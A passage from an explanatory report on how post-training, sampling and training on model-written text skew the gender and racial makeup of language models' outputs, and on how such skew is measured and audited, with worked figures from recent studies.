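if all the stories about one group earn the same reward. With equal rewards for both groups, the exponential is 1 and a 60/40 split stays at 60/40, however weak the penalty. If stories of the commoner kind earn 0.1 more and β is 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. They go from 1.5 to 11.1, which is about 92% against 8%. The same advantage for the rarer kind would turn 60/40 into 17/83, so preference training can reverse a skew as well as enlarge it.

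Such an advantage can arise without anyone choosing it. Developers usually train a separate model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. If people very slightly prefer the familiar version of a story, as Kay and colleagues' participants did with image results that fitted the stereotype, the scores may reflect that preference.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows how much a small advantage can matter. With β at 0.001, which the paper describes as a commonly used value, an advantage of 0.1 makes one of two answers that were equally likely before training more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Under common settings like this, there is no varied solution to find, so even a perfect training algorithm with unlimited computing power would produce mode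 collapse, the tendency of a model to give its most likely kind of answer almost every time. The usual explanation had been that the algorithm fails to find a varied solution that does exist.

They also tested equal rewards by training a language model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) to produce a random whole number, either 1 or 2. The model received a reward of 1 for either answer and 0 for anything else. Across a range of penalties and repeated runs, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the two answers. In most of them, that answer was "1", which the model had been more likely to give before this training.

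This result is more skewed than the formula predicts, since equal rewards should leave the original ratio unchanged. The most likely reason is that almost nothing holds the ratio in place during training. Every split gets the same average reward, so only the penalty counteracts chance drift towards one answer. With β at 0.001, the penalty for moving from 60/40 to 100/0 is 0.0005, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, and describes the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

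Training may narrow a model's answers less in open-ended conversation. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a smaller model on real chat requests with two standard algorithms, the average number of clearly different answers to a prompt fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one and 3.88 with the other, both well within the margin of error. One of the other measures, the variety of word sequences, rose. Their remedy raises the reward for good answers that the original model seldom gave. In the test with two numbers, it brought many runs close to an even split, but it is designed to make all good answers equally likely, not to match proportions that a developer has chosen.

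### What happens to a minority of raters

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied opinions on which people reasonably disagree and a rater's vote depends on values. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions, such as planning a trip in detail or keeping the itinerary flexible. The questions cover six cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, which was that copy's target. Because both sides of every value serve as targets, the model before this training chooses the target side in 50% of cases on average.

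In the reward experiments, Dierking and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 on scores learned from simulated raters. In some runs the raters were unanimous, and in others a random 25% or 45% of the labels favoured the opposite side. The table gives the share of new questions on which the trained side's action became the model's more likely answer. Their paper uses β for the inverse of the penalty strength, but the values here follow the formula above.

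| Raters who favour the trained side | Strong penalty (β = 0.2) | Weak penalty (β = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 47% | 70% |

Under a weak penalty, the result was the same when a quarter of the raters disagreed as when they all agreed. This is because the model that learned the scores gave the majority's action the higher score on at least 83% of questions in every run with 75/25 labels, and under a weak penalty a small difference in score is enough to decide the action. With 55/45 labels, the typical difference was 0.01 or less, but at β = 0.001 a difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Those scores favoured the majority's action on only about two-thirds of the new questions, which is close to the 70% in the table.

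The percentages count questions, not sampled answers. A model that matched its raters exactly by choosing the majority's action 75% of the time on every question would score 100%. Answers that the model wrote in its own words are better evidence of a change in what users would read. A second language model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully supports the trained side. With unanimous raters, the average rating rose from 4.42 under the strong penalty to 6.16 under the weak one, though about a third of the answers under the weak penalty were malformed and were left out of the average.

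The change also affected whether the model took the side users asked for. Before training on example answers for one side, Llama-3.1 chose correctly on 88% of questions when told which side to take, whichever side that was. Afterwards it did so on only 0.9%. Further training on recognising which answer belonged to which side raised this to 95%, but the model still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions. Developers can therefore restore a model's ability to take either side on request without removing its skewed default.

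None of these questions is about nurses or engineers, and the training was designed to push in one direction. Ordinary post-training mixes many goals, some of which may counteract a stereotype. Audits of released models, including one of 1.5 million generated personas, are a better guide to the size of the skew in practice.

### Example answers and larger models

Post-training on example answers can cause mode collapse even without rewards. It uses the same cross-entropy penalty as pretraining, but the model now copies the proportions in the examples, a much smaller and more uniform collection than the original text. If nearly every example story about a nurse features a woman, the model's odds of making a nurse a woman move towards that proportion, whatever they were in the base model.

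Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, measured the loss of variety in released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They had each base model and its post-trained version write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model then labelled every story for eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location, the genre and the cultural context. They measured variety by the entropy of the labels, which is zero if every story gets the same label and rises as the stories spread more evenly over more labels.

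Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training the order reversed. Asking a model to think of several ideas first, or to write several different stories in one reply, increased variety somewhat but did not close the gap. The exception was Llama, whose variety stayed roughly constant across model sizes when it was asked for several stories.

This is probably because larger models fit the example answers more closely. When Springer and colleagues trained their own models, those that predicted the example answers best also produced the least varied output, and adding more examples reduced variety further. They also trained models on sets of about 200,000 simple stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics in equal numbers. The more varied the topics in the training set, the more varied the topics in the output. Raising the temperature was a poor way to restore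 lost variety, because it made the stories worse and, beyond a certain point, did not make them more varied.

To remedy this, they put short tags describing the content before each passage in the original training text, and later train the model on example answers without changing how it predicts the tags. When it answers, the model first samples some tags and then writes text that fits them. In their largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a model with ordinary post-training and the base model.

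A model can lose variety without becoming more skewed. It could set all its stories in one village and still divide the characters equally between women and men. Springer and colleagues did not count women and men, but their labels included names and cultural contexts, and a model that draws on fewer of these will usually write about fewer kinds of people. The larger models collapsed further, so there is no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models grow.

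### Training on model-written text

A growing share of the text on the web comes from language models, and developers also use models to produce training text. A model trained on this text copies its proportions, including any skew that sampling has added.

Suppose a model gives "she" 60% and "he" 40%, and developers sample a large body of text from it at T = 0.7 and train a new model on this text alone. The new model starts at 64/36. If they repeat the process, each round raises the odds to the power 1/0.7 again, and after five rounds the split is about 92/8. At T = 0.9, five rounds give only 67/33. At T = 1, the proportions stay the same on average, but they drift by chance in a finite sample, and a kind of person who disappears from the text can't come back. Researchers call this gradual loss of rare content "model collapse".

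Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether bias grows in this way. They trained a small model, with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 short human-written biographies divided equally among 28 occupations. They then had the model write new biographies at T = 0.9, trained on those, and repeated this for five rounds. In the "seeded" version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography. In the "few-shot" version, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three real ones. They also compared training the same model further in every round with going back to an earlier version and training only that on the latest text.

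Their main measure tested how well the model identified occupations by having it read a real biography and choose between two related occupations, such as nurse and physician. For each occupation, the researchers calculated the difference between the model's success rates on men's and women's biographies, then combined the squares of these differences into one score. The score is zero if the model does equally well on both for every occupation, and it rises if, for example, the model recognises female nurses more reliably than male ones.

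| | After human text | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, seeded | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.90 | 19.38 |
| Same model, few-shot | 13.18 | 16.36 | 15.64 | 13.45 |
| Earlier version, seeded | 13.18 | 17.51 | 14.15 | 17.92 |
| Earlier version, few-shot | 13.18 | 16.39 | 18.15 | 18.90 |

The gap grew in the first round in all four versions, and in three of them it was still well above its starting point after the fifth. In the few-shot version that kept training the same model, the gap peaked at 18.82 in the second round and then fell almost to where it began. By then the model was performing badly in general, and its score on MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, had fallen from 42.1% to 24.6%, about what guessing would achieve. When a model chooses occupations badly for everyone, the gap between men and women can't be as large.

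Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. The first round supports this, since the gap widened while the MMLU score barely changed in most versions. The evidence from later rounds is less clear. In the seeded version that kept training the same model, the largest jump in the gap, from 15.90 to 20.37, came in the fourth round, after the MMLU score had dropped to 35.5%. The models also got steadily better at predicting text, but this is weak evidence that they had not begun to collapse, because it was measured on each round's training text, and model-written text is easier to predict.

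Other tests of bias gave mixed results. In the same version, the score on SoFA, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypes about different groups, doubled from 0.509 to 1.020. But on CrowS-Pairs, which pairs a stereotypical sentence with a slightly altered one, the share of pairs in which the model assigned the stereotype the higher probability fell from 57.8% to 55.6%. The experiment used one small model and one kind of text. Its main measure concerns how a model reads biographies, so it gives only indirect evidence about how many of the nurses a model writes about are women.

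In the seeded results, the gap widened even though people had written about half of the words. The first 30 tokens of a biography usually reveal the person's gender, so the proportions of women and men in each occupation can hardly have changed from round to round. The added bias therefore probably came from what the model wrote about women and men after the opening, which counting women and men would not have revealed.

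## How group-level skew is measured

To measure group-level skew, an evaluator chooses a prompt, collects many answers to it, and records an attribute of each answer. The evaluator then compares the share of answers with each value of that attribute to a target distribution, and checks whether chance could explain the difference. The arithmetic is simple, but the evaluator's choices affect the result and can change which of several models looks fairest.

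### From a prompt to a share

The prompt has to leave the attribute open, so an audit could use "Write a story about a nurse" but not "Write a story about a nurse called Maria". In *Generating the Modal Worker*, an audit of occupational profiles, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) sent every request in a separate conversation, because a model may balance its answers when earlier ones are in its context. They kept each model's default temperature to approximate what ordinary users get, and collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from three models and 1,000 from a fourth.

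Their prompt made the model fill in a gender field, which makes counting easy but forces the model to state a gender that a story could leave out. For ordinary prose, the evaluator needs a rule for assigning gender. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, dropped texts without gendered pronouns, counted a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and counted the rest as female. Dropping texts can change the measured skew. If 850 of a thousand nurse stories use "she", 50 use "he" and 100 use neither, women are 94% of the nurses whose gender is known but 85% of all the nurses.

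Skew in favourability is harder to record, because a program has to score each text and may have biases of its own. In an example from *FAIRPAIR* (Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick, 2024), a standard classifier rated an insulting sentence 43% more likely to be an insult when the researchers changed only "white man" to "black man". *FAIRPAIR* avoids this problem by having models continue the same opening about John and about Jane, then rewriting the John texts to be about Jane. The program scores only texts about Jane, so any difference must come from what the model wrote. The texts originally about John mentioned money and technology more often, while the others mentioned family and hobbies more often.

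### How many samples are enough

If a model makes a share p of its nurses women and an evaluator samples n stories, the standard error of the observed share is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that. An observed 50% in 100 stories has a standard error of 5 percentage points and a margin of about 10, so the model's true share could easily be 42% or 58%. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples.

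| Samples | Margin at an observed 50% | Margin at an observed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points | ±11 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±2 points |
| 10,000 | ±1 point | ±0.6 points |

An evaluator should choose the number of samples in advance, based on the size of the skew they want to detect. Suppose the target share is 50% and the model's true share is 55%. With about 780 samples, an observed share above 53.5% is significant at the usual 5% level, and a model at 55% will exceed that figure about 80% of the time (80% power). With 100 samples, the observed share has to reach about 60%, and the test would detect the skew only about one time in six. Comparing two models takes more samples because both shares are uncertain. Distinguishing a model at 55% from one at 50% with the same power takes nearly 1,600 samples from each.

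Testing many occupations can produce false alarms by chance. If a model had no skew in any of 41 occupations, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about two. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore used a correction that limits the share of false alarms among the results they reported.

Text scores have no simple formula for chance, but an evaluator can measure the ordinary variation directly. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues calculated how much the John texts differed from the Jane texts on average (B), and how much the texts within each set differed from one another (V₁ and V₂). Their measure is B² / (V₁ × V₂). If two John texts typically differ by 0.5, two Jane texts also by 0.5, and a John text and a Jane text by 0.6, the result is 0.36/0.25, or 1.44. A value near 1 would mean that changing the name made no more difference than drawing another sample. The estimates began to settle at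 around 100 samples for most of the six models tested. The larger models had smaller differences between John and Jane, but those differences stood out more because the larger models' texts also varied less within each set.

Drawing more samples from a prompt makes the measurement more precise for that prompt only. When testing Gopher, Rae and colleagues tried both 100 and 800 samples per prompt, and chose 100 with a larger set of prompts. The extra samples made them more certain about each prompt, but results varied so much between prompts that a small set of prompts could have misrepresented the model.

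### What the measures record

The simplest measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's shares and the target. If women make up 90% of the nurses and 20% of the engineers in a model's outputs, and the target is 50%, the errors are 40 and 30 points and the mean absolute error is 35. If the errors kept their signs, the average would be only 5 points, because the shortage of female engineers would offset most of the excess of female nurses.

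Lum and colleagues used three measures. Their "neutrality" score is the average absolute difference between the men's and women's shares, which is twice the mean absolute error from 50%, or 0.70 here. Their "skew" score averages the signed differences to show whether the outputs lean towards men or women overall. Here it is −0.10, a slight lean towards women. Their "stereotype" score counts a difference as positive if it favours the gender that is in the majority in that occupation, so it is also 0.70. A model that made 90% of its nurses men and 80% of its engineers women would have the same neutrality score but a stereotype score of −0.70.

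Chance makes absolute measures too high. Lum and colleagues took 30 samples per occupation from some models and 64 from others. With 30, a model with an exactly 50% chance of making each worker a woman would still show a mean absolute error of about 7 points, because chance departures from 50% count as errors in either direction. With 1,000 samples, this error falls to about 1.3 points. Two models can therefore be compared on such a measure only if the evaluator takes the same number of samples from each or corrects for the difference.

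Entropy, which Springer and colleagues used to measure the variety of stories, needs no target distribution:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ)

For two groups, entropy is 1 when the shares are equal and 0 when every output is about the same group. If 90% of the nurses in a model's outputs are women, entropy is 0.47, compared with 0.54 for American registered nurses, 87.8% of whom are women. Entropy is good for detecting mode collapse, but it doesn't show which group is larger, since it would also be 0.47 if 90% of the nurses were men.

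Lift measures how much more often an attribute appears with a role than it appears in general:

lift = P(attribute | role) / P(attribute)

If women make up 90% of a model's nurses and 45% of all its characters, the lift is 2. A lift of 1 means no link between the attribute and the role. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) counted an association only if its lift was at least 2 and it passed a statistical test. Small groups can reach that threshold more easily than large ones. A group that makes up 1% of all characters and 3% of the prisoners has a lift of 3. But if half of all characters are women, a model whose nurses are 90% female has a lift of only 1.8, and a model with only female nurses has a lift of exactly 2.

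Regression separates a general preference for one group from an exaggeration of existing differences. Let p be women's share of an occupation in the workforce and q their share in the model's outputs. The evaluator fits a line through all the occupations:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

If the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1, the model matches the workforce. Suppose women are 20% of the workers in one occupation and 80% in another. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 2, the model squares the odds, so women's shares become 6% and 94%, which exaggerates the difference between the occupations. With an intercept of 0.69 and a slope of 1, it doubles the odds, so the shares become 33% and 89%, which raises women's share in both. Van der Linden and colleagues measured the intercept at each group's median share of the workforce, so that it describes a typical occupation.

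The slope and intercept also give some indication of where a skew came from. If a model's original proportions matched the workforce and a single word decided the gender, halving the temperature would square the odds, raising the slope to 2. A reward that favoured women equally in every occupation would multiply all the odds by the same factor and change only the intercept. Other causes could produce the same numbers, though. A line can also fit well on average even if the model is far off for some occupations.

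### Choosing the target distribution

Evaluators mostly use one of three standards: equal shares for each group, each group's share of the workforce, or no link between the attribute and the role. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, define bias as a departure from whichever distribution suits the application. They cite a US figure that 92% of dental assistants are women. The table applies that figure to three hypothetical models.

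| Women among the model's dental assistants | Women among all its characters | Compared with equal shares | Compared with the workforce | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 50% | +42 points | 0 | 1.84 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | −42 points | 1.00 |
| 70% | 70% | +20 points | −22 points | 1.00 |

The model with 92% women matches the workforce exactly but fails the other two standards. The model with 70% women passes only the test of no link, because it writes about women equally often in every role.

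Equal shares require no outside data and avoid repeating labour-market divisions that might discourage some readers. They work less well when groups differ in size, because giving each of ten religions a tenth of the characters would make some very small religions look common. Equal shares can also be wrong. Shrestha and Srinivasan give the example of health advice, where the risk of a disease may depend on age or sex.

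Anyone can check workforce figures, and a model that matches them does not mislead readers about who does a job. But van der Linden and colleagues call them a descriptive baseline, not an ideal, and warn that matching them can make inequality seem natural. The figures also vary by country and year, and the American statistics that van der Linden and colleagues used had no category for non-binary people. A novelist or a teacher may have no reason to want characters in the same proportions as a labour survey.

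The standard that two attributes should be unrelated can be applied to any pair, including pairs for which nobody collects statistics. But a model that made every character a man would meet it, because gender would not vary with any other attribute. The standard also flags associations that hardly anyone would object to. In Le Jeune and colleagues' stories, for example, farming was associated with living in the countryside, so the researchers asked people to judge separately which associations were harmful.

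Ko, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Different Bias Under Different Criteria*, showed how much the choice of standard matters for real models. They used ambiguous sentences, such as one in which a secretary goes to a meeting with a construction worker "because he was asked to", and asked the model whom the pronoun meant, allowing "unknown" as an answer. For each occupation, they subtracted the rate at which the model chose it when the pronoun was of one gender from the rate when it was of the other. The average size of this difference is 0 for a model that treats both genders equally. They also fitted a line relating the difference to the occupation's actual gender ratio. Because the difference runs from −1 to 1 and the ratio from 0 to 1, a model that matched the workforce would have a slope of 2.

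| Model | Average difference (equal treatment = 0) | Slope (workforce = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 0.24 | −0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 2.10 |

GPT-4o mini was the most biased model by the first standard and among the closest to the workforce by the second, while Llama-2 7B Chat was the reverse. Qwen2's negative slope means it tended to choose against the stereotype, which the average difference alone would not have shown. Ko and colleagues counted the option each model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the scores reflect the models' most likely choices rather than the proportions users would get from random sampling.

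Ko and colleagues also asked 58 people to choose the least objectionable of three answers: an occupation with many women, an occupation with few, and "Not Sure". Their choices had a slope of 1.41, and they chose "Not Sure" only about a quarter of the time. The researchers conclude that people prefer answers in line with the workforce, but the participants chose one answer at a time. Someone might find the conventional answer the least objectionable in a single case and still want half of the nurses in a thousand stories to be men.

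Shrestha and Srinivasan report a similar split for several Llama and Qwen assistants, which showed no bias when measured against equal shares but notable bias when measured against workforce figures. Their method may explain part of this. They compared how well each model predicted whole sentences that differed in a gendered word. If the score is averaged over all the tokens, as is usual, a strong preference for one word barely changes it. In a sentence of eight tokens, a 90% to 10% preference for "she" would appear as about 57% to 43%.

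### How wording and context change the result

Tests of Gopher gave early evidence that such measurements can be fragile. Rae and colleagues adapted the GPT-3 test, which uses the prompt "The [occupation] was a", to 76 occupations, with lists of female words, such as "woman" and "mother", and male words. As in the GPT-3 test, they took the logarithm of the female-to-male probability ratio for each occupation, but they averaged its absolute value. Gopher gave male words the higher probability for about two-thirds of the occupations. Across those occupations, the average logarithm was −0.74, meaning that female words were about half as probable as male ones if the logarithm is natural. Carpenter and sheriff were among the occupations most skewed towards male words, and dietitian and receptionist were among those most skewed towards female words.

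The same test, run on six models with between 44 million and 280 billion parameters, showed no consistent relationship between size and bias. With "was" in the sentence, bias fell slightly as the models grew, but with "is" it did not. Counting only the words "male" and "female", instead of the full lists, made the measured bias much smaller. A researcher who tried only one version could have reported a trend that the others did not support.

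The words used for the groups also affected the scores when Rae and colleagues measured the tone of Gopher's continuations. Texts about "White" people and about "Black" people both scored low, while texts that mentioned no race were slightly positive. The continuations for "White" often contained "racist" and "racism". Rae and colleagues attribute this to writers seldom mentioning that someone is white unless race is already the subject. The low score was therefore weak evidence of how Gopher described the many characters whose race it left unstated.

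Averaging over many prompts keeps a measurement from depending on any one prompt, but it can hide skew that changes direction between contexts. Suppose a model makes 90% of its nurses women in hospital stories and 10% in war stories. The average is 50%, although neither set of stories is balanced. *Bias and Volatility* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's total skew into bias risk, which remains after averaging over contexts, and volatility risk, which depends on the context. In each kind of story, one gender's share exceeds an equal share by 80% (0.9/0.5 − 1 = 0.8), so the total skew is 0.8, all of it volatility risk. If women were 90% of the nurses in both kinds of story, the total would still be 0.8, but all of it would be bias risk. Liu and colleagues found that bias risk was the larger part in most of the twelve older models they tested. Models trained on human preferences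 had less total skew but more volatility risk.

### Short tests and realistic tasks

The test with "The [occupation] was a" has no sampling error, because the evaluator reads the probabilities directly from the model. But few people use a language model to complete such a sentence. Lum and colleagues studied whether such short tests predict skew in longer texts. They used 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men. For the short test, they compared the probabilities of male and female words after "[occupation] is". For the longer texts, they asked for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to work in the occupation, a profile of an imaginary user of a product, and a short paragraph for someone learning English.

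For each of their three measures, they ranked seven models on the short test and on each kind of longer text. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The nine correlations between the short test and the longer texts ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12. The least biased model on the short test was never the least biased on the corresponding longer test. Rankings on one kind of longer text did not predict rankings on another well either. With two more models included, the average correlations between the kinds of longer text were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18, so a model that did well on bedtime stories could do badly on profiles.

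With only seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Its models are also several generations old. But the correlations stayed low across different wordings of the short test and the longer prompts, and anyone who uses a short test to choose a model for writing stories needs evidence that the test predicts bias in stories. Lum and colleagues recommend testing a model on the task it will be used for. They add that even their longer prompts only approximate real use.

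### When a model writes the test

Researchers usually decide in advance which groups to compare, and may overlook groups that none of them belong to. Perez and colleagues therefore had a language model propose the groups. They started with a list of 31, based on categories protected by American law and on earlier research. They repeatedly showed the model five of these under the heading "List of groups that should be treated with equal respect" and let it continue the list, until they had 10,000 different group names.

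The model wrote the questions in a similar way. Perez and colleagues took 20 offensive questions from an existing collection, replaced the group in each with a placeholder, and had the model write 100,000 more. They asked the chatbot these questions about each group and found that it was offensive more often about white men than about Jainist people. They suspected that the chatbot's written instructions led it to favour minorities. Some questions drew offensive replies more than half of the time, so how often the chatbot was offensive depended heavily on the questions.

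Some of the proposed groups were useless, such as "people who like brunch" and "Gnomes". The model that proposes the groups is also biased and may rarely propose some groups of people. With 10,000 groups, a test at the 5% level would flag about 500 by chance even if the chatbot treated them all alike. Perez and colleagues recommend the method only for finding candidates that people then review, and a long, untidy list is still useful for that.

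The result of a bias test can depend on which model writes the questions. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, had seven models write 1,000 questions each and used them to test four chatbots for toxic replies about women. Llama-3 8B was clearly the worst of the four on all the questions combined, but it appeared to be the best on Mistral 7B's questions alone. A developer could therefore present the worst chatbot as the fairest, either by happening to choose Mistral or by trying several question writers and reporting the most favourable result.

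The ranking of models also changed when other conversation came before the test questions. In a test with questions about gay people, Gemma-2 9B looked less discriminatory than the smaller Gemma-2 2B when each question was asked alone. When the same questions followed a few exchanges about school mathematics or health, the larger model did worse than the smaller one. Zollo and colleagues suggest using several kinds of test together and publishing the questions and code, so that others can check whether the result depends on one choice.

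They also showed that an evaluator can measure the wrong attribute. They had GPT-4o write 250 CVs for a social work job and made four copies of each, changing only the name and email address to suggest a White, Black, Asian or Hispanic applicant. Five models summarised the CVs. Scores on the standard measure of summary quality, which counts the words shared with a reference summary, were almost the same for all four groups, and Llama-2 7B had the highest average score. Another language model then played a hiring manager who read only the summaries. With Llama-2's summaries, it chose White applicants for interview at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic applicants. With Gemma-2 2B's summaries, the largest gap was under 2%.

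The simulated manager was much less biased when Llama-2 summarised the CVs without names and the researchers added the names afterwards, so most of the gap probably came from the summaries. In one pair of summaries written by another of the models, John Harris's was more positive and about a third longer than Diego Hernandez's, and only Harris got an interview. Yet Hernandez's summary scored higher on the quality measure. Comparing tone, length and word choice across groups would have suggested that Gemma-2 was the fairer model.

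## What audits of recent models found

Researchers outside the AI companies usually cannot see a model's training text, so they audit the model by collecting and tallying its answers. Audits from 2025 and 2026 still find large skews between groups, even in models with nearly perfect scores on older bias tests. The direction of the skew is harder to predict. The same model can exaggerate one stereotype and reverse another, and some groups hardly appear in its answers.

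### One gender per occupation

Van der Linden and colleagues asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of workers in 41 American occupations, and compared them with official workforce statistics for 2023. They report more than 1.5 million profiles, but the sample sizes they give for each occupation add up to about 1.27 million. All four models are now old, and their providers had retired some of the versions by the time the study appeared in June 2026.

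For most occupations, the models consistently generated profiles of one gender. The first two columns of figures below show the shares of profiles belonging to the most common gender and the most common racial or ethnic group in the median occupation. The last column shows the difference, in percentage points, between women's share of the profiles and their share of the workforce, estimated from a curve fitted to each model's results.

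| Model | Commonest gender | Commonest racial or ethnic group | Women, compared with the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 97% | +9.1 |
| Mistral-medium | 100% | 86% | +6.9 |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 79% | +10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 62% | −7.6 |

The average entropy for gender was 0.15 for Mistral, 0.30 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for Gemini, compared with 0.66 for the workforce. An occupation split 83% to 17% has an entropy of 0.66, and one split 98% to 2% has an entropy of about 0.15. Mode collapse would produce lower entropy like this.

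In most occupations, the models chose the gender that holds the majority in reality, which exaggerated existing divisions. They overrepresented men in trades that men already dominate, such as truck driving and electrical work, and women in nursing and childcare.

### Reversed majorities

In 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model, most of the profiles were of the gender that is the minority in that occupation's workforce. Twenty of these reversals favoured women. For example, women are 23% of American chefs, but they were between 59% and 100% of the chefs in each of the four models' profiles. Gemini had ten reversals, more than any other model. Women were 78% of its engineers and 85% of its software developers, compared with 15% and 20% in the workforce.

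Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that training meant to increase diversity overcorrected. If so, it mostly replaced one default with another. They add that some people may welcome extra women in prestigious professions as an aspiration, so whether this is an error depends on the target distribution. But a company aiming for equal shares would be slightly further from that goal with 85% women than with 20%.

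The study's figures for women seem to contradict one another. When van der Linden and colleagues fitted one curve to all four models, women came out 6.1 points below their workforce share in the median occupation, where they are 36% of workers. The four separate curves in the table average 4.8 points above that share, and a simple average over all occupations also shows slightly too many women. The likely reason is that the fitting method gives less weight to outliers and may have treated many of the reversals as outliers. This could also explain why Gemini has a negative figure despite generating so many female engineers. The separate curves are the better guide, but neither kind of curve describes an occupation such as chef.

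Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, found an overshoot that is probably unwelcome. They used 826 completed copies of a personality questionnaire that measures, among other traits, psychoticism, which psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. Five models each invented a person to fit every questionnaire. The researchers then changed the answers to maximise the psychoticism score, left the other traits unchanged, and repeated the exercise.

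The share of non-binary characters rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links psychoticism to being non-binary. Earlier research links it to men, and the share of men did rise with Llama 3.1 70B, from 78% to 94%. The results for GPT-3.5 hardly changed. These models are also old, but the findings show how simple counts can mislead. Someone who only counted the non-binary characters GPT-4o wrote could mistake a link with antisocial behaviour for good representation.

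### Missing groups and minor roles

With the original questionnaires, none of the five models produced any Muslim or Jewish personas. Three produced no Black personas in ten rounds of 826, and GPT-4o produced about four in the same number. Every persona from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, was a White heterosexual man. The right target distribution is not obvious, because GPT-4o wrote the questionnaire answers while playing students, most of them young women. But any reasonable target would probably include some Black people among more than 8,000 personas.

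Van der Linden and colleagues also found very few Black workers in the models' output. In the median occupation, about 11% of American workers are Black, but the fitted curves put the share below 1% for all four models. GPT-4's output had exceptions for a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver. Averaged over occupations and models, the share of Black workers was 9 percentage points too low and that of White workers 31 points too low, while the Hispanic and Asian shares were 17 and 12 points too high.

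Part of the shortfall in White workers comes from double counting in the statistics. American labour statistics usually count a Hispanic worker as White, Black or Asian as well, whereas the models gave more than 99% of their profiles a single label. As a result, the differences for the four groups add up to −11 points instead of about zero. Counting everyone once would shrink the White shortfall by perhaps a third. Double counting cannot explain the shortfall in Black workers in the same way, because few Hispanic workers in the United States are counted as Black.

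Averages over occupations can hide skew within individual occupations. Gemini's housekeepers were 99.9% Hispanic and its cooks 96%, even though its average entropy for race, 1.26, was close to the workforce's 1.32. Across all four models, the Hispanic share of housekeepers was about 48 percentage points above the real share.

The profiles also left out a real difference in pay. In the occupations with enough data, American men earned a median of $7,592 more a year than women. Three of the models typically gave men and women in the same occupation identical salaries, and Gemini's median gap was $750. A researcher who used such profiles in place of survey respondents would find almost no pay gap.

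A group can also appear mainly in minor roles. For *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories from five now-obsolete models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2). No prompt mentioned race, gender or sexual orientation. Some prompts asked for one successful character, such as an American student who excels in science. Others asked for two characters of unequal standing, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. The researchers estimated each character's race from the racial makeup of real people with the same first name.

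In the first kind of story, 71% to 84% of the characters were White, depending on the model and the subject. Other groups typically appeared at 22% to 66% of their share of the population. They appeared more often in the second kind of story, but mostly as the person who needed help. The table shows how many times four names appeared in the stories about school.

| Name | One successful student | Star student | Struggling student |
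|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |

In the stories the models wrote, Maria was 37 times as likely to be the struggling student as the star. In one story from Claude 2.0, John tutors Maria, who has just moved from Mexico, in her native language, Spanish. A careful moderator might object to that story, but not to one in which John helps Maria with algebra. A simple count of Hispanic names would also have been misleading, because the 13,580 struggling Marias would have counted as an improvement in representation.

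The roles also varied with the setting. In stories about school, Asian women were less than half as likely to be the struggling student as the star, but in stories about work they were almost four times as likely to hold the weaker position as the stronger one. An audit of school stories alone would have misrepresented how these models portrayed Asian women.

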